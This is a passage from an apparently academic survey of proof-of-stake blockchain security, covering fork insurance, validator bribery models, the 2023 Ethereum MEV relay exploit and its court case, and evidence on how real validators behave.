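With 100,000 coins staked and γ = 0.9, users can buy up to 30,000 coins of cover. An exchange that expects to pay out 5,000 coins' worth of dollars in an epoch buys 5,000 coins of cover. If 34 validators fork the chain, the protocol sets aside 30,600 of their coins for claims and burns the other 3,400. Without the burning, an attacker could buy all the insurance and get its own stake back.

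The market for cover also shows how much an attacker could steal with a fork, which a designer otherwise has to guess. In June 2023, Ethereum held assets worth about $410 billion but had only $33 billion staked. Deb and colleagues argue that this gap is less alarming than it looks, because reversing a trade between two tokens on the same chain undoes both sides. The danger is to payments that trigger something irreversible elsewhere, such as a bank transfer from an exchange. Users who make such payments can insure them or wait for the length of the epoch and check that no conflicting branch has appeared. If demand for cover exceeds supply, premiums rise and attract more stake.

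Deb and colleagues promise that no honest user loses money, but their insurance pays out in the chain's own coin. If the exchange has paid out dollars and the fork halves the coin's price, the 5,000 coins it receives cover only half of its loss. The fund also contains only what the chain has slashed. If a coalition of 67 blocks the evidence, insured users get nothing until a recovery fork takes the coalition's stake.

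## Can an outsider buy the validators?

The coalitions in the last section formed because their members wanted to double-spend, but an outsider who owns no stake can also form one by paying validators to break the rules. A Byzantine party that accepts losses to harm the chain can bribe rational validators that would never have attacked on their own. A committee of 100 with 40 rational validators may therefore run safely for years until someone bribes them.

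Nakamoto expected a miner with most of the computing power to protect the coin, because the miner's future income depended on it. Bonneau (2016), in *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, pointed out that a miner who gets its majority through bribes has no such income to protect, because it knows the majority will not last. Bribery also influenced the design of proof of stake. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2016), its researchers found that small bribes could defeat any design without deposits. The attacker pays owners to move their coins to new addresses and hand over the keys to the old, empty ones, then uses those keys to sign a false history.

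Smart contracts let a briber and a validator deal without trusting each other. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) described contracts for bribing miners and left open whether they would work under proof of stake.

### Paying only when the attack fails

The cost of a bribe depends on when the briber has to pay it. Suppose 100 validators on a chain without slashing vote between two branches, A and B, and the branch with more votes wins. A validator earns 10 coins if it voted for the winner and nothing otherwise. Everyone expects A to win, but a briber wants B to win and offers 11 coins for each B vote.

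| Validator's choice | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for A | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for B without a bribe | 0 | 10 |
| Vote for B, bribe due whatever happens | 11 | 21 |
| Vote for B, bribe due only if B wins | 0 | 21 |
| Vote for B, bribe due only if A wins | 11 | 10 |

An unconditional bribe makes B the better vote whether A or B wins, but the briber has to pay everyone who accepts. If the briber pays only when B wins, a validator that expects A to win still does better by voting for A, so "everybody votes for A" remains an equilibrium.

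The last row shows the attack from *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), which credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Voting for B is again better in both columns, so all rational validators vote for B, B wins, and the briber pays nothing. The briber only has to show that it could pay. At most 50 validators can vote for B and still lose, so putting 550 coins in a contract is enough, and the briber gets them back.

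Validators could defeat the attack and still collect some of the bribes if 51 voted for A and 49 for B, since A would win and the 49 would be paid. But this arrangement is unstable, because each of the 51 earns 10 coins and would earn 11 by switching. Buterin considers large deposits a better defence, because a bribe then has to exceed the deposit that a validator risks.

### Which bribes does slashing defeat?

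Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analyse a proof-of-stake chain on which every validator is rational. A fork succeeds if validators with a third of the stake sign conflicting blocks, and the coin's price then falls. The briber pays in dollars, so the fall does not reduce the bribe. They call a bribe guided if a validator receives it for signing conflicting blocks, whatever the result, and effective if the validator receives it only when the fork succeeds.

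Without slashing, any guided bribe makes honest behaviour unstable. One small validator cannot cause a fork alone, so it can take the money without lowering the token's price. Bribery does not always lead to a fork. In some equilibria, the validators that accept hold just under a third of the stake, and each of the others refuses because its signature would bring down the price. It is also an equilibrium for every validator to accept, because once enough others have signed, one validator's refusal cannot prevent the fork. If the price then halves, validators as a group end up with only two-thirds of the wealth they would have had by staying honest, even with the largest total bribe the model allows.

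Now add slashing. Suppose 100 validators have each deposited 1,000 coins worth $1 apiece, and a successful fork cuts the price to $0.40. A briber offers a guided bribe of $500. Counting only the deposit and the bribe, a validator ends up with:

| Others who sign twice | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 34 or more | $400 | $500 |

The validator should refuse if it expects the fork to fail and accept if it expects the fork to succeed. The general result has two thresholds:

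- Honest behaviour is an equilibrium exactly when no bribe exceeds the validator's deposit at the old price, here $1,000.
- "Everybody accepts" is an equilibrium when every bribe exceeds the deposit at the price after the attack, here $400.

Bribes between $400 and $1,000 therefore allow both outcomes. A more destructive attack takes smaller bribes to sustain, because it lowers the value of the deposits that validators would save by refusing. If the fork made the coin worthless, any positive bribe would be enough.

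This weakens Kannan and Deb's argument that a bribery attack costs at least a third of all stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang note that the argument depends on double-signers losing their deposits on the surviving branch. Even when they do, as in the example, the briber may have to cover only part of the loss, leaving the validators to bear the rest. If 35 validators expect one another to accept, a bribe of $500 each is enough, or $17,500 in total, while their deposits were worth $35,000 before the attack.

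If the briber has less than a third of the deposits' value, it cannot offer 34 validators more than $1,000 each, and there is always an equilibrium in which the fork fails. In January 2024, a third of the deposits was worth $21.5 billion for Ethereum, $793 million for Cosmos and $216 million for Tezos. An attacker needs that much to overcome validators that expect the chain to survive, but could spend less if they expect a fork.

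Karakostas and colleagues find that dilution, which denies offenders newly created coins, works like slashing. Neither deters censorship, because nobody can prove that it happened. Their model assumes that messages arrive on time and that the protocol always collects the deposit.

### Taking the risk out of accepting

Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion*, drop the assumption that the protocol collects the deposit. In their attack, an outsider whom they call the magnate wants to reverse its own payment and share the proceeds:

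1. The magnate locks the bribe in a contract on a second blockchain, whose security does not depend on rational validators.
2. Validators of the target chain commit to the attack and lock deposits in the same contract.
3. If those who commit have enough voting power, the contract signals the attack. Otherwise they go on following the protocol, and get their deposits back when the offer expires.
4. After a successful attack, each member that took part gets its deposit and a share of the bribe. A member that broke its promise loses its deposit.

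Suppose honest work earns 10 coins, a successful attack earns each member 12, and a validator that stays out of a successful attack earns nothing.

| | Too few commit | Enough commit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 10 | 0 |
| Commit | 10 | 12 |

Committing weakly dominates honest behaviour, because it is never worse and sometimes better. It is a strict equilibrium for everybody to commit, since anyone who deviates earns less. The deposit must exceed the most a member could gain by breaking its promise. If deviating from the wrong side could cost 1,000 coins, a deposit of just over 1,012 is always enough. On Ethereum, the members would escape slashing by censoring the evidence, like the coalition in the last section.

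The result depends on the tie in the first column. Locking up 1,012 coins for a week costs about one coin at 5% annual interest, so a validator that expects too few others to commit would earn 9 by committing and 10 by staying out. Honest behaviour then becomes a strict equilibrium again, though "everybody commits" remains one too. The magnate could restore the tie by paying the interest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a secure chain needs either some nodes that stay honest at a loss or laws that punish dishonest ones.

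*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack that needs no magnate. Validators sign up on a public list, and once enough have joined, they ignore everybody else and share the rewards. With 100 equal validators and 100 coins of rewards per round, a group of 91 earns about 1.10 coins each instead of 1. If the order of joining is random, each validator has a 91% chance of getting in, so its average income is still 1 coin. Joining is an equilibrium even without a bribe, because a validator that stays out while the others join earns nothing. The argument assumes that the coin's price holds. Yeo and Zhang justify this by keeping the number of excluded validators small enough that the exclusions could be mistaken for network trouble.

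### What would it cost on Ethereum?

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate the price of misbehaviour that Ethereum does not slash. In their BAR-style model, the Byzantine validators belong to the briber.

Their first attack reverses a recent block that is not yet final. An honest validator proposes a block, and the briber happens to have the next two turns. It pays validators to vote as if the honest block did not exist, and then to vote for its own replacement. Altruistic validators refuse the bribes and vote for the honest block both times. Ethereum adds a bonus worth 40% of a committee's votes to a punctual proposal, so if h is the altruistic share of the stake, the attack works when

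2h ≤ 0.4 + (1 − h), which means h ≤ 46.7%.

Each bribe only has to replace the small reward for one vote, so the bribes total less than 0.09 ether, or about $334 at July 2025 prices. According to Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, this is much less than the extra profit a proposer typically makes by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. Anyone who waits for finality is safe from this attack.

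The second attack pays validators to leave. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, had described a cruder version, in which an attacker reduces the others' income until some give up. Those who remain may earn more, and the attacker's share of the votes grows. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate what it would cost the largest staking group, with 23.9% of the stake, to reach a third, enough to threaten liveness. About 318,000 validators would have to leave. (The paper prints a total of 123,611 validators, but its arithmetic implies 1,123,611.)

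A validator that leaves keeps its stake of 32 ether but gives up its future income. Rewards per validator rise as others leave, from about 1.19 to 1.48 ether a year under the paper's formula, so the last to leave would cost the most to buy out. Nine years of income at the higher rate, discounted at 8% a year, are worth 9.23 ether. Paying this to everyone who leaves would cost about 2.9 million ether. The briber's own validators would earn only about 76,000 ether a year more, so the attack makes sense only for someone with another source of profit, which the paper puts at more than 250,000 ether a year. Validators could also take the money and rejoin under a new address, unless the briber paid them in instalments for as long as they stayed away.

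In the third attack, validators sell influence over the random number that decides who proposes blocks. Every proposer contributes to the number, and the last few in an epoch can change it by withholding their blocks. A validator with the last three turns can choose among eight results and auction the choice.

These prices differ widely because each depends on what the validator gives up. Higher rewards would raise all of them but also increase inflation. Finalising every block almost immediately would stop the first attack, and a longer wait for withdrawn stake would make leaving more expensive.

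### Bribes that arrive as transaction fees

Applications can create bribes by accident, without a special contract or an attacker who cares about consensus. Suppose a contract holds 100 coins. Alice can claim them by revealing a secret before a deadline, and Bob gets them back afterwards. Alice publishes her claim with a fee of 1 coin. Bob publishes a refund with a fee of 20 coins, which becomes valid only after the deadline. Only one of the two transactions can go through.

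A validator that includes Alice's claim earns 1 coin now. If every validator leaves it out, whoever proposes the first block after the deadline earns 20. A validator with a 10% chance of proposing that block expects 2 coins by waiting, so it censors Alice. One with a 1% chance expects 0.2 and includes her claim. Whether Bob's offer works depends on how concentrated the stake is, which the contract's designer may never have considered.

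Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) call this timelock bribing in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* and model such effects as three connected games. In the application game, users such as Alice and Bob decide which transactions to make, with what fees and when. The network game determines who sees these transactions and when. In the blockchain game, validators choose which transactions to include and in what order, which determines everyone's balance. An application is secure in this model if its participants cannot expect to earn more when it runs together with the other games than when it runs alone. Alice and Bob's contract fails this test if validators take the fee.

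The earlier composition theorem by Zappalà and colleagues assumes that the games are independent. For payment channels, this means that every transaction gets into the chain on time, which is what Bob pays to prevent. The new framework requires a proof of independence instead. Even in a simple model where every transaction is public, miners can have a reason to depart from the consensus protocol once an application makes the order of transactions valuable. The gain from a fork, which the designers of TRAP and similar protocols have to estimate, can therefore change whenever someone launches a new application.

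### What happens to the thresholds?

Several theorems in earlier sections leave these payments out. The rational validators in *CoBRA* ignore any promise that the chain's own ledger does not guarantee, and TRAP counts only the loot, the deposits and its own reward. A contract elsewhere can make outside promises and threats credible. In the earlier TRAP example, each of two rational nodes earned 5,000 coins by joining a fork or 5,280 by betraying it. Suppose each first locks 2,800 coins in a contract on another chain. The contract confiscates the coins of any node that exposes the fork. TRAP has to identify the traitors to pay one, so the contract can identify them too.

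| | The other node joins the fork | The other node betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Join the fork | 5,000 | −160 |
| Betray | 5,280 − 2,800 = 2,480 | 2,560 − 2,800 = −240 |

Joining is now better in both columns, and the trap no longer works.

Designers can treat a validator under such a contract as Byzantine, as *CoBRA* does. The theorems still hold, but they protect against less because bribed validators count toward the Byzantine limit. With 10 Byzantine validators out of 100, *CoBRA* tolerates 56 rational ones, but only 23 if an outsider could buy all of them, which is no better than the classical limit. Karakostas and colleagues point out that a briber with unlimited funds can break any system whose participants are all rational.

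Between these extremes, an outsider must bribe enough validators to exceed the limit. In a committee of 100 with 10 Byzantine validators, that takes 24 bribes. If the bribes are for signing twice and slashing works, each costs up to a validator's stake of 1,000 coins, or 24,000 in total. If they are for staying silent, each only has to replace the lost rewards. At the 10 coins per window in the earlier *CoBRA* example, a little over 240 coins per window would stop the chain. The earlier bound on censorship by an adversary that pays from its rewards does not limit an outsider. An attacker could also divide its money between bribes and its own stake, and Karakostas and colleagues leave that combination of rational and Byzantine validators as an open problem.

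## Do real validators behave like the nodes in the models?

The cheapest bribes in the last section work only if real validators will deviate for a small profit. Ethereum publicly records every slashing, but there is much less evidence about deviations that nobody can prove.

### Who gets slashed

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashings from the start of Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain in December 2020 to 15 May 2023. In 230 cases the validator had cast conflicting votes, and in the other 18 it had proposed two blocks for the same slot, the 12-second turn each proposer gets. About 81% of the offences were detected within ten slots, or two minutes.

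*Slashings*, a running tally by the staking-operator tracker Rated, listed 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents by 2026. That is a tiny number for a chain that had more than 1.2 million active validators in September 2025 (cryptonewz, 2025).

Neither count records why a validator signed twice, so neither gives an exact split between errors and attacks. But the incidents look mostly like errors. The exchange Kraken accounts for 108 of the 573 validators, Bitcoin Suisse for 99 and the operator Ankr for 50. The largest incident involved 77 validators, whose stake was far below the third needed for a fork. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators at about the same time. One group had moved away from its hosting provider two months earlier, and investigators believe a second copy of the setup was also signing.

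Attacks can account for only a small part of the total. A lone validator normally earns nothing from a conflicting vote, so most of the 230 were probably mistakes. Proposing two blocks can be profitable, but there were only 18 such cases, including the one described below.

In May 2025, Ethereum cut the immediate penalty for slashing from 1/32 of a validator's stake to 1/4,096, which provides a rough test of whether the penalty deters misbehavior. In its latest six-month period, which began after the cut, Rated counted 27 slashings, about half the average pace since 2020. If the larger penalty had been deterring many validators from breaking the rules, the number should have risen, although better safeguards at large operators might have hidden an increase in deliberate violations.

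### The double-spends of 2020

Attackers have forked proof-of-work chains for profit, with no stake to lose. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite two such forks from 2020, which cost $5.6 million on Ethereum Classic and $70,000 on Bitcoin Gold. Bitcoin Gold had already suffered a much larger theft in 2018.

Both chains are far smaller than Bitcoin. Attacks on them are to be expected under the model by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, since a majority of the computing power costs less to obtain on a small chain. The thefts show that some people attack when it is profitable, but they do not show that the chains' regular miners were responsible, because an outsider with rented machines would have left the same record.

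### Profits from ordering transactions

A proposer decides which transactions go into its block and in what order, and the order can be worth money. In a sandwich attack, a trading bot sees that someone is about to buy a token, buys it first to push up the price, and sells right after the victim buys. McMenamin and colleagues cite research showing that such opportunities are common on Ethereum and that people take them.

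Most validators now leave this work to specialists. They run MEV-Boost, a program that lets a proposer sell the right to fill its block. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions.) Companies called builders assemble blocks and bid for that right, and a trusted go-between called a relay passes the best offer to the proposer. The proposer signs the block's header, a short summary that commits it to the contents without showing them. The relay reveals the transactions only after the proposer has signed, so the proposer can't copy the bots' trades.

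None of this breaks the consensus rules, so an honest node may do it too. But it shows that most validators will install extra software to earn more.

### The proposer who signed twice

On 2 April 2023, one proposer got around the relay's protection. Flashbots' *Post mortem*, by the organisation that maintains the relay software, describes how:

1. On 16 March, the proposer registered a validator. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M*, it deposited the minimum of 32 ether, then worth $57,500.
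2. When its turn to propose approached, it published several trades as bait. They accepted any price, so sandwich bots prepared large purchases around them and sent these to a builder.
3. The builder put the bots' trades into a block and sent it to a relay called ultra sound, which offered the header to the proposer.
4. The proposer signed a false header, with zeros in two of the required fields.
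5. The relay checked the signature but not the header. It tried to publish the block, and other nodes rejected it as invalid. The relay revealed the transactions to the proposer anyway.
6. The proposer built its own block, which broke up the sandwiches and took the bots' money, and signed that too.

Normally the second block would have had to compete with the relay's block, which has a head start. Here the relay's block was invalid, so the second block had no competition.

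Ethereum slashed the validator for signing two conflicting headers. Sproul's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* puts the usual penalty at about 1 ether. Unchained quotes Polygon's security chief, who compared a $25 million profit with an $1,800 penalty and said the system had relied on a "gentlemen's agreement". Flashbots puts the gain at about $20 million, or about 11,000 times the $1,800 penalty.

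The penalty was small because the validator offended alone. The extra penalty for offending together is three times the validator's stake, multiplied by all the stake slashed around the same time and divided by the total stake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains that Ethereum rounds the result down. For one validator with 32 ether on a chain with 24 million staked, the result is 3 × 32 × 32 / 24,000,000, which rounds to zero. Even losing the whole deposit would not have deterred the proposer, because deterrence would have required a stake of about 11,000 ether.

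Many of the models leave out this kind of deviation. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024), for example, assumes that rational validators never commit a slashable offence. In the four-node example, a lone double-signer lost its stake and gained nothing because it could not complete a fork. The April proposer did not need a fork or an accomplice, because its first signature gave it information it could profit from immediately. Safety and liveness both held throughout. The models also start with a fixed committee and examine which members have an incentive to deviate, whereas this validator apparently joined to carry out the plan.

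A software patch now makes relays reveal a block's contents only after they have successfully published it. Later that month, the same person reported another way to exploit double-signing. According to the relay logs that Miller cites in *Disclosure*, no one had ever used it. In November 2024, Asymmetric Research's *Corrupt Commitments* reported a similar flaw in a different relay.

### What the court decided

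In May 2024, US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that they had planned the operation for months and used shell companies to hide the proceeds. The jury at their trial in late 2025 could not agree on a verdict.

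On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. A wire fraud conviction requires a material misrepresentation, and she found that they had made none and that no market rules prohibited their trades (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She did not decide whether their conduct was moral or broke laws that the prosecutors had not invoked. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that industry lawyers welcomed the end of the prosecution's "honest validator" theory, which one critic feared would let the government write a code of conduct for validators.

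The ruling weakens the legal threat that Zhang and colleagues see as the alternative to relying on honest nodes, because a validator that breaks the protocol without lying to anyone can now cite it in its defense. The ruling does not bind other courts, though, and the prospect of arrest and trial is itself a deterrent.

### Waiting for a better block

A proposer can also earn more by delaying its block. It is supposed to publish at the start of its slot, but builders' bids tend to rise as new transactions arrive. If it waits too long, other validators vote as if it had missed its turn.

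The best evidence comes from the aftermath of the April exploit. Flashbots and others realised that a proposer with two slots in a row could ask for a block when it was too late to publish it, then read the contents and use them in its second slot. Relays therefore stopped handing over blocks more than two seconds into a slot. Within about 12 hours, some relays noticed that validators were missing their slots and raised the limit to three seconds. So some proposers had routinely been asking for blocks later than two seconds into their slots.

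It is less clear why they were late. Flashbots says that a proposer may be far from the relay or waiting for better bids, and that relays cannot tell an honest late request from a malicious one. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* attributes a rise in discarded blocks on 6 April to a combination of the patches, network delays and validators' strategies. Neither source estimates how many proposers delay on purpose or how much they earn by doing so.

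### Habit or calculation?

One explanation for this record is that most validators act as honest nodes because they run standard software unmodified, and finding and exploiting a profitable deviation takes skill and work. The other is that validators do weigh their profits, and follow the protocol only because large deviations are rarely profitable.

The rarity of slashing and the high participation on Ethereum and Cosmos fit both explanations, because a lone validator that signs twice or stays silent normally loses money. The useful evidence comes from cases where deviating is profitable. The spread of MEV-Boost is evidence against pure habit, although validators could download it ready-made. The relay flaw is some evidence for habit. It affected most relays, so many proposers could have used it, but only one did, and that one had to design an elaborate trap.

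Validators therefore seem to be held back more by the effort involved than by moral objections. This protection is weak because it disappears once someone publishes a tool that does the work. A designer who counts inactive validators as honest may see h shrink suddenly.

Several observations would help to separate the two explanations:

- Relays know when each proposer asks for a block and how high the bids are. A proposer's distance from the relay does not depend on the bids, so if requests come later when waiting is worth more, proposers are calculating.
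- If a tool makes an existing deviation effortless and many validators adopt it at once, only the effort was holding them back.
- A public contract could offer slightly more than the reward for a vote that breaks the rules but is not slashable. The share of stake that refused would estimate the altruistic share, which the attack by Soóki-Tóth and colleagues has to keep below 46.7%. On a live chain, however, this experiment would itself be an attack, and on a test network the coins are worthless.
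- Solana does not slash automatically, so validators there could look for accomplices by signing twice at little risk. Helius, a company that serves Solana users, writes that no Solana validator has ever been slashed. This says little by itself, because slashing there requires the others to organise a restart. A count of double signatures would be more informative.

### A few operators instead of many players

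In most of the models, each validator has a different owner. On Ethereum, Rated lists 76,780 validators for Binance and 63,487 for Coinbase. Together these are about an eighth of the 1.1 million validators in the calculation by Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, who estimate that the largest staking group holds 23.9% of the stake. Validator counts are only a rough guide to stake, because one validator may now hold anywhere from 32 to 2,048 ether.

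Concentrated ownership of validators weakens protocols that rely on rational nodes betraying their coalition. Suppose 40 of 100 validators are rational, none is Byzantine, and TRAP pays a traitor 33 deposits of L coins each. An owner with several validators in the coalition would pay part of that reward itself if it betrayed the others, and would get a larger share of the loot G if it stayed loyal.

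| Owners of the 40 validators | Gain from betraying | Gain from joining the fork | Smallest deposit per validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 owners with one each | 7.5L on average | G/40 | 0.33% of G |
| Four owners with ten each | 33L − 9L = 24L | G/4 | 1.04% of G |
| Two owners with 20 each | 33L − 19L = 14L | G/2 | 3.57% of G |
| One owner | 33L − 39L = −6L | G | None is enough |

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a deposit of about 3% of G, which covers the first two rows but not the third. Every row has the same number of validators, so a theorem stated in terms of k and t does not show the difference. Fewer owners can also agree on an attack more easily, and can do so by telephone instead of through a smart contract.

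Concentration also gives large owners more reason to protect the chain, because they bear more of the damage when the coin's price falls or an invalid block passes. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that small owners are correspondingly cheaper to corrupt, but that slashing largely removes this difference on Ethereum. That conclusion assumes that slashed stake is really lost. Large operators also risk losing customers, licences and reputations, which the models' utility functions leave out.

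Finally, validators that share an owner fail together. Castro and Liskov assumed independent faults, but the 573 slashed validators in Rated's data came from only 151 incidents. A single configuration error at Binance could make almost 7% of Ethereum's validators faulty at once, without anyone intending an attack.
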